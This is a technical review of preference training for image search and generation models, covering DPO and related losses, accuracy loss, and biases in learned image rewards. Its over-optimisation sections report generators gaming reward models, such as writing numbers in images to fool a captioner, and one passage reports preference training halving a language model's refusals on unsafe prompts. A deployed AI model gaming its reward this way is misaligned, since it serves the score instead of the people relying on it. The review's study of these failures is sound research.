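Preference training usually reduces an image search model's accuracy only slightly if the model also keeps training on matching pictures and captions. With that extra training, recall@1 for finding a picture from its caption fell by at most 1.5 points and sometimes rose, except with one loss function, which collapsed anyway. Without it, results range from a small gain to accuracy no better than chance.

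### What MAPLE lost and gained

Zhao and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter version of MAPLE with several combinations of losses. MAPLE's preferences come from another model. In the table, "caption search" means finding the caption for a picture, and "image search" means finding the picture for a caption. Both columns give recall@1 on MSCOCO. The Winoground columns measure how well the model makes fine distinctions.

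| Training loss | Caption search | Image search | Winoground text | Winoground image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive only | 74.0 | 54.4 | 42.5 | 20.5 |
| Contrastive, preference data only | 64.6 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 20.7 |
| Pairwise preference only | 51.9 | 52.4 | 48.8 | 34.7 |
| Listwise preference only | 57.1 | 55.4 | 48.0 | 36.5 |
| Contrastive and pairwise | 71.2 | 57.7 | 49.8 | 26.8 |
| Contrastive and listwise | 71.9 | 58.6 | 51.0 | 28.2 |

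The pairwise preference loss alone lowered caption search accuracy by 22 points but image search accuracy by only two. The listwise loss alone raised image search accuracy by a point. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the two directions differ. Some captions may have ended up too similar to every picture. Such a caption would outrank the right one in caption search, but it would still find the same picture first in image search if its similarity to every picture rose by the same amount. The preference loss wouldn't correct this, because it compares only four lookalike candidates at a time.

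Part of the drop in search accuracy comes from the data. Training with an ordinary contrastive loss on the preference data alone lowered caption search accuracy by 9.4 points and image search accuracy by 8.2, with almost no benefit on Winoground.

Mixing the preference loss with contrastive training on ordinary pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy in caption search and raised image search accuracy above the contrastive baseline. But it cut the listwise loss's gain on Winoground images from 16.0 points to 7.7. As Zhao and colleagues gave the preference loss more weight, ordinary search slowly got worse and accuracy on fine distinctions improved. They chose the weighting with the best average over both kinds of task, so their results may slightly overstate how well mixing works.

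The remaining loss of two points in caption search disappeared when the contrastive loss also used the lookalikes as extra wrong answers. That version scored 75.3 on caption search and 57.3 on image search without preferences, and 75.5 and 60.3 with them. The complete MAPLE recipe therefore did not reduce ordinary search accuracy on MSCOCO.

### DPO, IPO and a loss that collapsed

Zhang and colleagues compared three preference losses on their own retrieval model, using their AI-generated preferences for attractive pictures. They added the contrastive loss from pretraining to each. The ImageNet column gives accuracy in recognising object categories, and the next two give recall@1 for image search.

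| Preference loss | ImageNet | MSCOCO | Flickr30K | HPIR aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 40.2 | 66.5 | 59.4 |
| DPO | 82.2 | 40.2 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 39.7 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| RRHF, at its peak | 82.1 | 40.1 | 67.6 | 62.2 |

DPO left ordinary search accuracy almost unchanged, and IPO lowered it by about a point or less. Accuracy fell slightly more when Zhang and colleagues applied DPO to other models. On Flickr30K, CLIP's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 67.2% and DataComp's from 73.4% to 72.2%, while both models' MSCOCO scores changed by less than a point.

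RRHF, a simpler method from language models, has no reference model. Its row in the table shows little loss of search accuracy because it reports the model after about 100 of the 650 training steps. After that, search accuracy fell rapidly to a level the researchers call unacceptable, though they give no figures. They blame the lack of regularisation, but the reference model barely regularised their DPO loss either. MAPLE also has no reference model, and it trained for eight epochs with a contrastive loss without collapsing.

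The strength of the loss is a more likely cause. They write RRHF as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Without a sigmoid, the gradient does not shrink once the preferred picture scores well above the other. If raw cosines are used as the probabilities, the gradient with respect to the preferred picture's similarity has size 1, compared with about $0.05\times0.5/0.25=0.1$ for their DPO loss with $\beta=0.05$ and a similarity of 0.25. The same contrastive loss would then have to counteract a gradient ten times as large.

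This calculation is only a guide, because dividing by the sum over the database would shrink the RRHF gradient, and the researchers tuned each loss separately without listing the settings. Isolating the reference model's effect would require training with the same DPO loss with and without the reference, which none of these studies did.

### Does DPO mainly push the rejected item down?

Afzali and colleagues, who built their preference pairs from known labels, give two reasons for adding a KL penalty on clean pictures. First, the preference dataset is small and consists mostly of altered pictures, so keeping the model close to the original on those pictures doesn't guarantee that it stays close on ordinary ones. The second reason comes from a result in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024).

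Let $\rho_w$ be the preferred item's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ the same ratio for the rejected item. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\rho_w^{\beta}}{\rho_w^{\beta}+\rho_l^{\beta}},\qquad \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\rho_w}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\rho_l}\right|=\frac{\rho_l}{\rho_w}$$

Both ratios start at 1, so the two gradients are equal at first. If the preferred item's probability has doubled and the rejected item's has halved, the gradient on the rejected item is four times as large as the gradient on the preferred item. This happens because the loss depends on logarithms, which change faster when a number is small. Afzali and colleagues derive the same ratio for IPO. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model what to avoid more readily than what to produce, but they support this only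 with theoretical analysis.

But a retrieval model adjusts similarities, not separate probabilities, and DPO pushes the two similarities equally hard. Suppose the preferred picture has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2. Raising the first picture's similarity and lowering the second's by the same small amount increases the preferred picture's probability by a third more than it decreases the rejected one's. This reverses the asymmetry in the theorem, so the theorem is a weak argument for the KL penalty in image search.

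A more serious problem is that other items can gain more than the preferred one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in language models and called it likelihood displacement. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained. In a larger test, training a Llama model to prefer some refusals over others lowered its refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers also lose probability on test examples, so the effect isn't limited to the training pairs.

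Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations. The same geometry applies to image search when the image network is frozen. DPO then moves the query's embedding a small distance $\eta$ times the arrow $u_w-u_l$ from the rejected picture to the preferred one. Apart from a small correction for the query's length, the similarity of any picture $k$ changes by

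$$\Delta s_k=\eta\,u_k\cdot(u_w-u_l)$$

If the two pictures have cosine similarity $c$, the preferred one gains $\eta(1-c)$. A third picture whose embedding points exactly along the arrow gains $\eta\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. If $c=0.9$, these gains are $0.10\eta$ and $0.45\eta$, so the third picture can gain more than four times as much as the preferred one. If $c=0.99$, it can gain 14 times as much.

These are upper limits, and a real collection may contain no picture in exactly that direction. Still, the calculation suggests that hard negatives are risky, because people choose them for their resemblance to the right answer. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, removing the most similar pairs prevented the fall in refusals better than adding a supervised loss. A retrieval model that must learn fine distinctions can't discard such pairs, so it needs a loss that also covers the rest of the collection.

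### An experiment that ended at chance

Kakarla and Bulusu Venkata trained CLIP without any such loss. Their method, Retrieval-DPO, does composed image retrieval on FashionIQ, where each query is a picture of clothing plus a written description of how to change it. The labelled target is the preferred picture, and a lookalike found by automatic search is the rejected one, so no person compared the two. Despite its name, the method uses the RankNet loss, applied to cosine similarities divided by CLIP's temperature and scaled by $\beta$, with no reference model or KL penalty.

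CLIP without fine-tuning found the target among its first ten results for 21.2% of queries. BLIP-2, another vision-language model, reached 45.4% after fine-tuning with a contrastive loss. Retrieval-DPO found the target in the first ten results for 0.02% of queries and in the first 50 for 0.10%, exactly the rates that random ordering would give in a collection of 50,000 pictures.

Kakarla and Bulusu Venkata offer four explanations:

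- The model processes text and images separately, so it can't combine the written change with the original picture.
- The loss rewards a larger gap between two pictures, not a place in the top ten.
- Some rejected pictures are too easy, and others are near-duplicates of the target.
- The image network stays frozen.

Neither the separate networks nor the frozen image network can explain a fall from 21% to chance, because the CLIP baseline without preference training has both. The mismatch between the loss and recall also exists with Zhang and colleagues' DPO loss, yet their model kept its accuracy. Bad negatives could lower accuracy, especially when nothing protects the rest of the ranking.

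The training settings may also have contributed. The learning rate was twice that of Zhang and colleagues and five times that of Afzali and colleagues, and training ran for ten epochs. Such large updates could have erased much of what CLIP's text network had learned.

An error in the code is at least as plausible. The paper describes the text network as frozen in some places and trained in others. It also describes a baseline that uses cosine similarity to compare image embeddings of 1,024 numbers with text embeddings of 512, which is impossible because cosine similarity requires embeddings of the same length. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against DPO for image search.

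The training loss is a bad guide to search quality. It settled at about 0.55, which at a temperature of 0.01 and $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to a cosine similarity about 0.03 higher for the target than for the lookalike. Anyone watching only the loss would have thought training was working.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The contrastive loss has the best evidence for preserving ordinary search accuracy, because Zhao and colleagues trained the same model with and without it. Adding it to the pairwise loss recovered 19 of the 22 points lost in caption search. It isn't sufficient by itself, since RRHF collapsed even with a contrastive loss.

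There is some direct evidence for using a KL penalty on clean pictures, but it comes only from labelling tasks. Afzali and colleagues trained CLIP on altered food photographs and varied the penalty's weight $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 2. On SUN397, a set of scenes the model hadn't trained on, a large weight improved accuracy on clean pictures but left the model more vulnerable to misleading text, while a very small weight had the opposite effects.

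The effect of the penalty weight $\lambda$ depends on how strong the preference loss is. In their main experiments, Afzali and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ for DPO and $\lambda=0.01$ for IPO. At the start of training, the gradient of the preference loss with respect to $h_\theta$, the growth in the log-probability gap, has size 0.5 for their DPO loss and 100 for their IPO loss, so the penalty was 20,000 times weaker for IPO relative to the preference loss. Accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures fell by 0.4 points with DPO and by 6.6 with IPO. The two losses differ in other ways, but the IPO penalty was probably too weak to have much effect.

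Afzali and colleagues also report that their preference losses changed CLIP's outputs less than cross-entropy did, and treat this as an advantage of preference training. They measured this by the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary pictures, the same quantity their penalty keeps small. They don't say whether they also used the penalty in the cross-entropy run. If they didn't, the smaller change may be due to the penalty rather than the preference losses.

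These studies don't provide comparable evidence that a reference model protects accuracy. MAPLE kept its accuracy without one, and Zhang and colleagues' DPO model kept its accuracy with one that hardly influenced training. A reference model with a larger $\beta$ might protect accuracy, but none of these studies tested that in isolation.

Stopping RRHF training early prevented the damage to ordinary search accuracy but gave up most of the benefit. At its peak, RRHF had gained 2.8 points on aesthetics, compared with 8.2 for DPO. To know when to stop, researchers have to test ordinary searches throughout training, as Zhang and colleagues did.

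Averaging the model's weights over training may help too. Afzali and colleagues do this in all their reported results, counting the original and final models more heavily. On clean SUN397 pictures, their method scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than a more common kind of averaging for KTO and IPO, but 0.4 points lower for DPO. They report no results without averaging, so its full effect is unknown.

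## What do learned image rewards get wrong?

A search model can stay accurate through preference training and still serve people worse, because the reward may be wrong. One problem is over-optimisation, where the model learns to favour images that score highly but don't look good. This gets worse with longer training. The other is a mismatch of taste, which is present from the start. The reward may accurately describe what some people like but not what the searcher likes.

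### High scores for bad images

Black and colleagues documented two early cases in 2023, both from training Stable Diffusion with DDPO. In one, they rewarded images that are hard to compress. Training added sharp edges and fine noise to pictures of animals, and eventually the generator produced only noise. In the other, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward depended on LLaVA's description of the image. The generator learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Training had produced the same kind of typographic attack that fools CLIP, without anyone designing it.

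Training on rewards also changed the style of images when nobody had asked for it. With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, naturalistic animals turned into artistic drawings, probably because the top-rated images in the predictor's training data are mostly artworks. When the reward measured only how well images matched the prompt, as judged by LLaVA, they still became more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues suggest that this may be because pictures of animals riding bikes or playing chess are usually cartoons, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, scores rose partly because the images became easier for LLaVA to recognise.

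The best-known example of lost variety comes from Clark and colleagues, who got near-identical images after long training with DRaFT. Training on HPS v2 also changed style, generally making images more colourful and less like photographs. A model trained on a mixture of three rewards sometimes drew elaborate pictures even when the prompt called for a simple style. A style learned from 45 animal prompts also carried over to other subjects, so a reward's quirks can spread well beyond the training prompts.

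In another experiment, Clark and colleagues exploited a scoring model on purpose. They gave the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded images that a standard classifier labelled as a cat. The animals kept roughly their original shape but took on cat-like textures. If a reward model relies on texture in the same way, ordinary training could exploit that weakness by accident.

### One score rises while another falls

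Researchers measure over-optimisation by training on one reward and checking the images with another. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and checked with the LAION predictor. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to drop before the generator had made 25,000 images. They call the effect mild.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on the CLIP score alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, and the score from ICT, a reward model the group had developed earlier, by 6.2%. But HPS had fallen by 2.8%, and HP, another of the group's reward models, by 4.4%. Nearly all of this happened after step 200, so a short test run would not have shown it.

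A lower score from another model doesn't prove that people like the images less. The clearest human evidence is still Xu and colleagues' RAFT experiment, in which people's preference for the new images fell from one round of training to the next.

### Bright, busy pictures

Two studies of inpainting, where a model fills in a marked part of an image, compared nine reward models directly. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported the original experiments, and *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extended them. For each prompt, an inpainting model produced 16 versions, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a preference pair for DPO. The preferences therefore come from reward models, although several of these learned from human choices.

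The researchers did this with two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and had GPT-4 rate the results out of 100 on two benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench.

| Pairs chosen by | BrushNet, BrushBench | BrushNet, EditBench | FLUX, BrushBench | FLUX, EditBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 57.0 | 83.9 | 67.0 |
| Chance | 79.2 | 56.8 | 83.5 | 66.9 |
| HPS v2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
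| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Average rank from all nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

Training on HPS v2 barely helped BrushNet, while training on PickScore raised its rating by about three points. Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that HPS v2 gives higher scores to pictures with bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, and BrushNet's pictures are already vibrant, so training on HPS v2 made them garish. On FLUX, which produces plainer pictures, HPS v2 did slightly better than PickScore. But the differences on FLUX are small given that GPT-4's average rating of an unchanged model varies by about 0.4 points.

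The most worrying result came when the researchers gave HPS v2 more versions to select from or trained on more pairs. Scores from HPS v2, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION predictor all rose, but GPT-4's ratings fell sharply in the later stages. Ba and colleagues assume that when training exploits one reward, other reward models will give lower scores. Here, the scores from the three other reward models rose too, apparently because those models share some of HPS v2's bias.

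BrushNet may have deteriorated under HPS v2 partly because it changed faster. The researchers tuned each set-up separately and used a learning rate 100 times as high for HPS v2 as for PickScore. GPT-4 is also an imperfect substitute for human raters. On 500 pairs of inpainted images, it agreed with them 86% of the time, only four percentage points more than HPS v2 did. Shen and colleagues also ran a blind test with 30 volunteers, but it compared models trained on the average rank with rival systems, so it doesn't show whether people also saw the decline under HPS v2.

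### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the images get worse. Black and colleagues chose by hand the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate. This works, but someone has to look at the images, and the model misses whatever it might have learned from further training.

A KL penalty is supposed to make this unnecessary, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Black and colleagues cite research on language models suggesting that the penalty may achieve no more than early stopping. Their method, which has no penalty, scored higher on all four test prompts than DPOK, a similar method that uses one. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO also reach different conclusions about whether their methods need the penalty.

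Clark and colleagues tried both remedies, but found that scaling down the LoRA matrices after training worked better. They could also add the matrices from two models, one trained for PickScore and one for HPS v2, and adjust the mixture without more training. A person still has to choose the scale by looking at the results, but can change it for each use.

### Do several rewards work better than one?

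Training on several rewards at once should help if their errors differ. *ICG* (Bian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cover images for videos and films. Training on CLIP similarity alone distorted the pictures. Adding HPS v2 made them more realistic but could give them too much contrast, and adding PickScore reduced the excess contrast.

To test the idea, Ba and colleagues compared each new image with the original model's image for the same prompt. They counted how often the new image scored higher on all four rewards (CLIP, HPS, ICT and HP) and how often it scored lower on all four. Ten annotators also compared images from the researchers' method, PG-OT, with those from other versions. All figures are percentages.

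| Training | Higher on all four | Lower on all four | Annotators preferred PG-OT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.3 |
| HPS only | 8.0 | 3.1 | 74.2 |
| HP only | 13.7 | 4.1 | 61.3 |
| Weighted sum of all four | 13.4 | 2.6 | 79.6 |
| PG-OT | 17.1 | 2.4 | – |

The weighted sum did no better than HP alone at raising all four scores, though it caused fewer complete failures. In the human comparison, PG-OT beat the weighted sum about as often as it beat the untrained model, which suggests the sum brought no visible improvement. HP alone came much closer to PG-OT, so choosing a good reward mattered more than the number of rewards.

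The human evaluation figures are less precise than they look. Ba and colleagues used 300 prompts, but all seven win rates they report correspond to whole numbers out of 93. If each rate comes from 93 comparisons, it could easily be off by five points.

Ba and colleagues blame over-optimisation partly on the usual loss for this kind of training,

$$\mathcal{L}=C-\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

which subtracts the weighted rewards from a constant $C$ meant as an upper limit. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, and they argue that one limit for all of them biases the gradient. But $C$ is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient at all. The real weakness is that the loss gives training no reason to stop. A prompt whose images are already as good as they can get still pushes the model towards higher scores, and from there the easiest way up may be to exploit the reward's errors.

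PG-OT sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the original model generates 50 images for the prompt. The method keeps an image only if no other image scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The kept images form the Pareto frontier. Training then moves the scores of weaker images towards this frontier using optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the least total movement. At intervals, GPT-4o checks some images for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the method drops the reward responsible and resumes training from an earlier version of the model.

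The method was designed to balance four rewards, but removing bad ones was one of its most effective parts. The frontier targets alone improved all four scores on only 7.4% of images, and adding GPT-4o's checks raised that to 14.9%. Only two of the rewards, ICT and HP, remained at the end.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

The inpainting studies combine rewards by ranking the 16 versions under each of the nine reward models and averaging the ranks. To see what any such average can and can't do, write the score from model $k$ as

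$$r_k(y)=q(y)+b(y)+e_k(y)$$

where $q$ is the quality people see, $b$ is an error that all the models share, and $e_k$ is an error specific to one model. Averaging over many models makes the $e_k$ largely cancel but leaves $b$ untouched. If every model overrates bright pictures, so does the average.

The results fit this. GPT-4 also rated the brightness, complexity and colour of images from the trained BrushNet models. The ratings for the version trained on average ranks were 74% to 82% of the way from the PickScore version's to the HPS v2 version's. In the later paper, Yuan and colleagues confirm that the average still leads to over-optimisation.

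Their new version replaces DPO's open-ended loss with a target. Let $R(y)$ be the share of the other versions that image $y$ beats, averaged over the reward models, and let $\delta_\theta(y)$ be the improvement in denoising that image since training began, as in Diffusion-DPO. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R(y_w)-R(y_l)-\beta\big[\delta_\theta(y_w)-\delta_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

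As with IPO, training narrows the gap once it has passed the target. Here the target also depends on how clearly the reward models prefer one image, so a slight preference leads to a smaller change in the model. GPT-4's rating rose from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet, which is within its usual variation, and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX. However, the new loss amplified the errors the reward models share. The researchers had to offset this by giving more weight to two models that measure only how well image and text match.

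Other changes to the average brought gains of similar size. Leaving out VQAScore, the least useful reward model, raised the FLUX rating to 89.0. Weighting each reward model by its earlier results raised it to 89.2, but those results were GPT-4's ratings on the same benchmarks, so this version had an unfair advantage. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Default training settings gave BrushNet 72.4 on EditBench, 11 points more than the researchers' tuned settings, so small differences in these ratings are not very reliable.

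### What could happen in a search engine

A retrieval model may find an image that exploits the reward among millions of pictures, even though it can't generate one. Suppose a reward is the sum of a picture's true quality and an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring picture then has an average error of about 2.1 in a collection of 400 and about 4.0 in a collection of 75 million. Its average quality rises by the same amount in this example, but real errors may be more extreme. A reward model might greatly overrate a few collages or heavily edited photographs, and in a large enough collection those would rank at the top.

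This is another reason to use a reward for reranking a shortlist, which contains fewer oddities, before using it to search a whole database.

Loss of variety would also look different in retrieval than in generation. A generator can make the same image repeatedly, while a search engine shows each item once. But a shopping site may hold dozens of near-copies of one product photo, and these get almost the same score, so if one reaches the first page, the others are likely to as well. Removing near-duplicates solves that problem, but the page could still show ten different sofas in the same kind of sunlit white room.

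People who supply images can also exploit a learned reward. Sellers and advertisers already adapt web pages to search engines. If a site ranks images by a public reward model such as PickScore, anyone can train a generator to score well on that model and upload the results. The search engine would then have to rank images made to exploit its reward, even though its own model generated none of them.

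All of this is inference from image generation and from how scoring works. The effects measured in search are milder. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and in *Seeing Through Words*, methods that rewarded looks alone did worse on relevance than the alternatives. A direct test would track one retrieval model's reward, people's ratings and the number of clearly different results on the first page throughout training.

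### Where a reward's taste comes from

Learned rewards are biased toward certain visual qualities even when nothing exploits them. Yuan and colleagues, who studied inpainting, looked for the origin of this bias in the training data. They took 1,000 image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, which was used to train PickScore, and 1,000 from the dataset behind HPS v2. GPT-4 scored every image for brightness, composition and colour. In the HPS v2 data, the preferred images scored higher by 1.4, 3.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2.

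Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPS v2 scores bright, busy, colourful images more highly and that PickScore has the opposite tendency. The data support the claim about HPS v2, but they suggest that PickScore has almost no bias either way and would seem to favour dull images only when compared with HPS v2.

It's unclear whether the difference comes from using paid labellers rather than app users, because the instructions also differed and the HPS v2 images came from generators of very unequal quality. A stronger generator may produce more detail and richer colour. If so, HPS v2 learned to recognise the better generator's images, and it gives busy pictures higher scores as a by-product. Testing whether the choice of labellers matters would require showing both groups the same images with the same instructions.

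A reward that reflects average taste, whatever the origin of that taste, causes trouble when a user asks for something else. HPSv3 gives low scores to deliberately unattractive photographs, and Clark and colleagues' generator produces elaborate pictures. In both cases, the reward favours something other than what the user requested.

### Advertisements in ten countries

Taste may also vary from place to place. In *GeoReward*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this using click data from an online shopping platform run by their employer, Alibaba. Each example has two pictures of the same product, and the preferred one is the one with the higher click rate in a given country. They left out pairs whose click rates differed by less than 10%, which left 823,000 training examples and 180,000 test examples from ten countries, including Brazil, France, South Korea and the United States. The preferences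 come from what shoppers did, although clicks are an imperfect sign of what people like.

The researchers started with Qwen2-VL and told it the product, the country and the two pictures. The country's name is only a word or two among many image features and product details, and the model tended to ignore it. They added three parts to correct this:

- For each example, the system looks up similar products in the same country's training data and checks which of the similar pictures got more clicks. This gives the model a hint, A or B.
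- A small network turns the country's name into two lists of numbers, $\gamma_c$ and $\eta_c$, which rescale and shift the image features $V$ to $\gamma_c\odot V+\eta_c$. The same picture therefore looks different to the model in each country.
- When the model gets a training example wrong, it receives an extra penalty if its internal signals for the country, the product and the picture were weak.

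GeoReward correctly predicted 60.4% of the test choices, 4.8 points more than Qwen2-VL with a small classifier on top (55.6%). The paper's headline gain of more than 15 points is relative to an ordinary fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, which scored 44.6%, worse than guessing.

A model may be able to reach even 55.6% without using the pictures. In each of the ten countries, the accuracies of the two Qwen2-VL versions add up to between 99.4% and 100.9%, as we would expect if one version always chose A and the other almost always chose B. GeoReward beats such a fixed answer by three to six points in every country, which is a small improvement but a real one, given the size of the test set.

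It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from including the country's name, because the main comparison has no version of GeoReward without it. The paper's second measure, sensitivity, is how often the model is right about the same product in both of two countries. It rose from 36.7% to 40.8%, but a model that isn't given the country's name can also be right in both when they prefer the same picture.

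Liu and colleagues tested how much local data GeoReward needs by cutting its Chilean training examples to 30%. They point out that it kept more than 85% of its accuracy in Chile, which fell from 61.1% to 52.8%. But if the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL did always give one answer, always giving the other would have scored about 56% there, more than GeoReward scored with the reduced data.

They then used GeoReward as the judge for DPO to train a model that designs advertising backgrounds for each country. In 59.6% of cases, GeoReward scored the resulting picture above the real picture with the higher click rate, up from 56.0% before this training. Because GeoReward supplied the reward and also scored the results, over-optimisation could raise this figure without making the pictures better. A third of the average gain comes from Australia, which rose by 12 points while the other countries gained between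 one and four. Only real click data could show whether Australian users prefer the new pictures.

### Rewards for individual people

Bian and colleagues went further and trained a reward for individual users. Their system, ICG, uses a title, a reference picture and a user's profile to generate a cover image suited to that user. They used public data on short videos (PixelRec) and films (MovieLens). For each user with at least six recorded items, they ranked the items by view counts or ratings and paired the top ones with the bottom ones. They then trained a CLIP-based reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

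The table shows how often it picked the higher-ranked item in unseen pairs.

| What the reward model receives | PixelRec (%) | MovieLens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Picture and title | 61.3 | 67.1 |
| Picture and user profile | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Everything | 85.2 | 86.2 |

These figures are far above the 60% to 77% that shared rewards usually reach on image comparisons, but film ratings record whether someone liked the film, not whether they liked its poster. The model does hardly better than chance with the picture alone, and the title helps a great deal, so it has probably learned a taste in films and videos more than a taste in images. The profile also includes the types of cover a user prefers. If the researchers worked these out from a history that contains the test items, part of the accuracy comes from leaked test data.

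Removing the personal reward made the generated covers less similar to the reference pictures and lowered their LAION rating from 4.87 to 4.54. In a separate test, 100 volunteers rated covers from four systems on a scale from 1 to 3. ICG averaged 2.42 for PixelRec and 2.53 for MovieLens, compared with 2.15 and 2.04 for the next-best systems. These ratings show that people found the covers appealing, but not that the personalization worked. Testing that would require asking people to choose between a cover made for them and one made for somebody else.

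Bian and colleagues also used the generated covers in a film recommender. The share of relevant films found in the first ten results rose from 17.9% with ordinary film posters to 20.2% with personalised covers. A simpler method, averaging the posters of films the user had already chosen, reached 19.0%, which is 1.2 points below the generated covers.

### One reward for everyone, or one each?

The best argument for personal rewards is that a shared reward can't satisfy people who disagree, and the same people may lose out each time. A personal reward avoids this if the person chooses consistently. It could also make the pictures across a site more varied, since different people would see different ones.

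A shared reward needs far less data about each person than a personalised one, works for new users, and is easier to check. With the 50 test comparisons per person in *Personalize at Test Time*, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of more than six percentage points, so researchers can measure the average benefit but can't tell whether a personalised reward works for any one user. Over-optimisation of a personalised reward would also be hard to notice, because only one person could say that the results had got worse.

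Personal rewards can also encode stereotypes. The profiles in ICG include gender, age and occupation, and Bian and colleagues suggest that men may prefer dark, professional styles and women pink, cute ones. When a system has little data about someone, a reward based on such a profile assigns them the average taste of their group. Using someone's country has the same problem, because a shopper in Seoul may have more in common with one in Paris than with their own neighbours.

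For image search, it makes sense to use a shared reward for faults that nearly everyone dislikes, such as blur or bad compression, and to leave style to the user. People can describe the style they want, or the site can offer a control. If the search adds an aesthetic rating to the similarity score, users could adjust the rating's weight $w$, and setting it to zero would let someone find the bleak photograph they asked for. The site could then learn a personal reward from each frequent user's choices, and rely on it more as it collects more choices.
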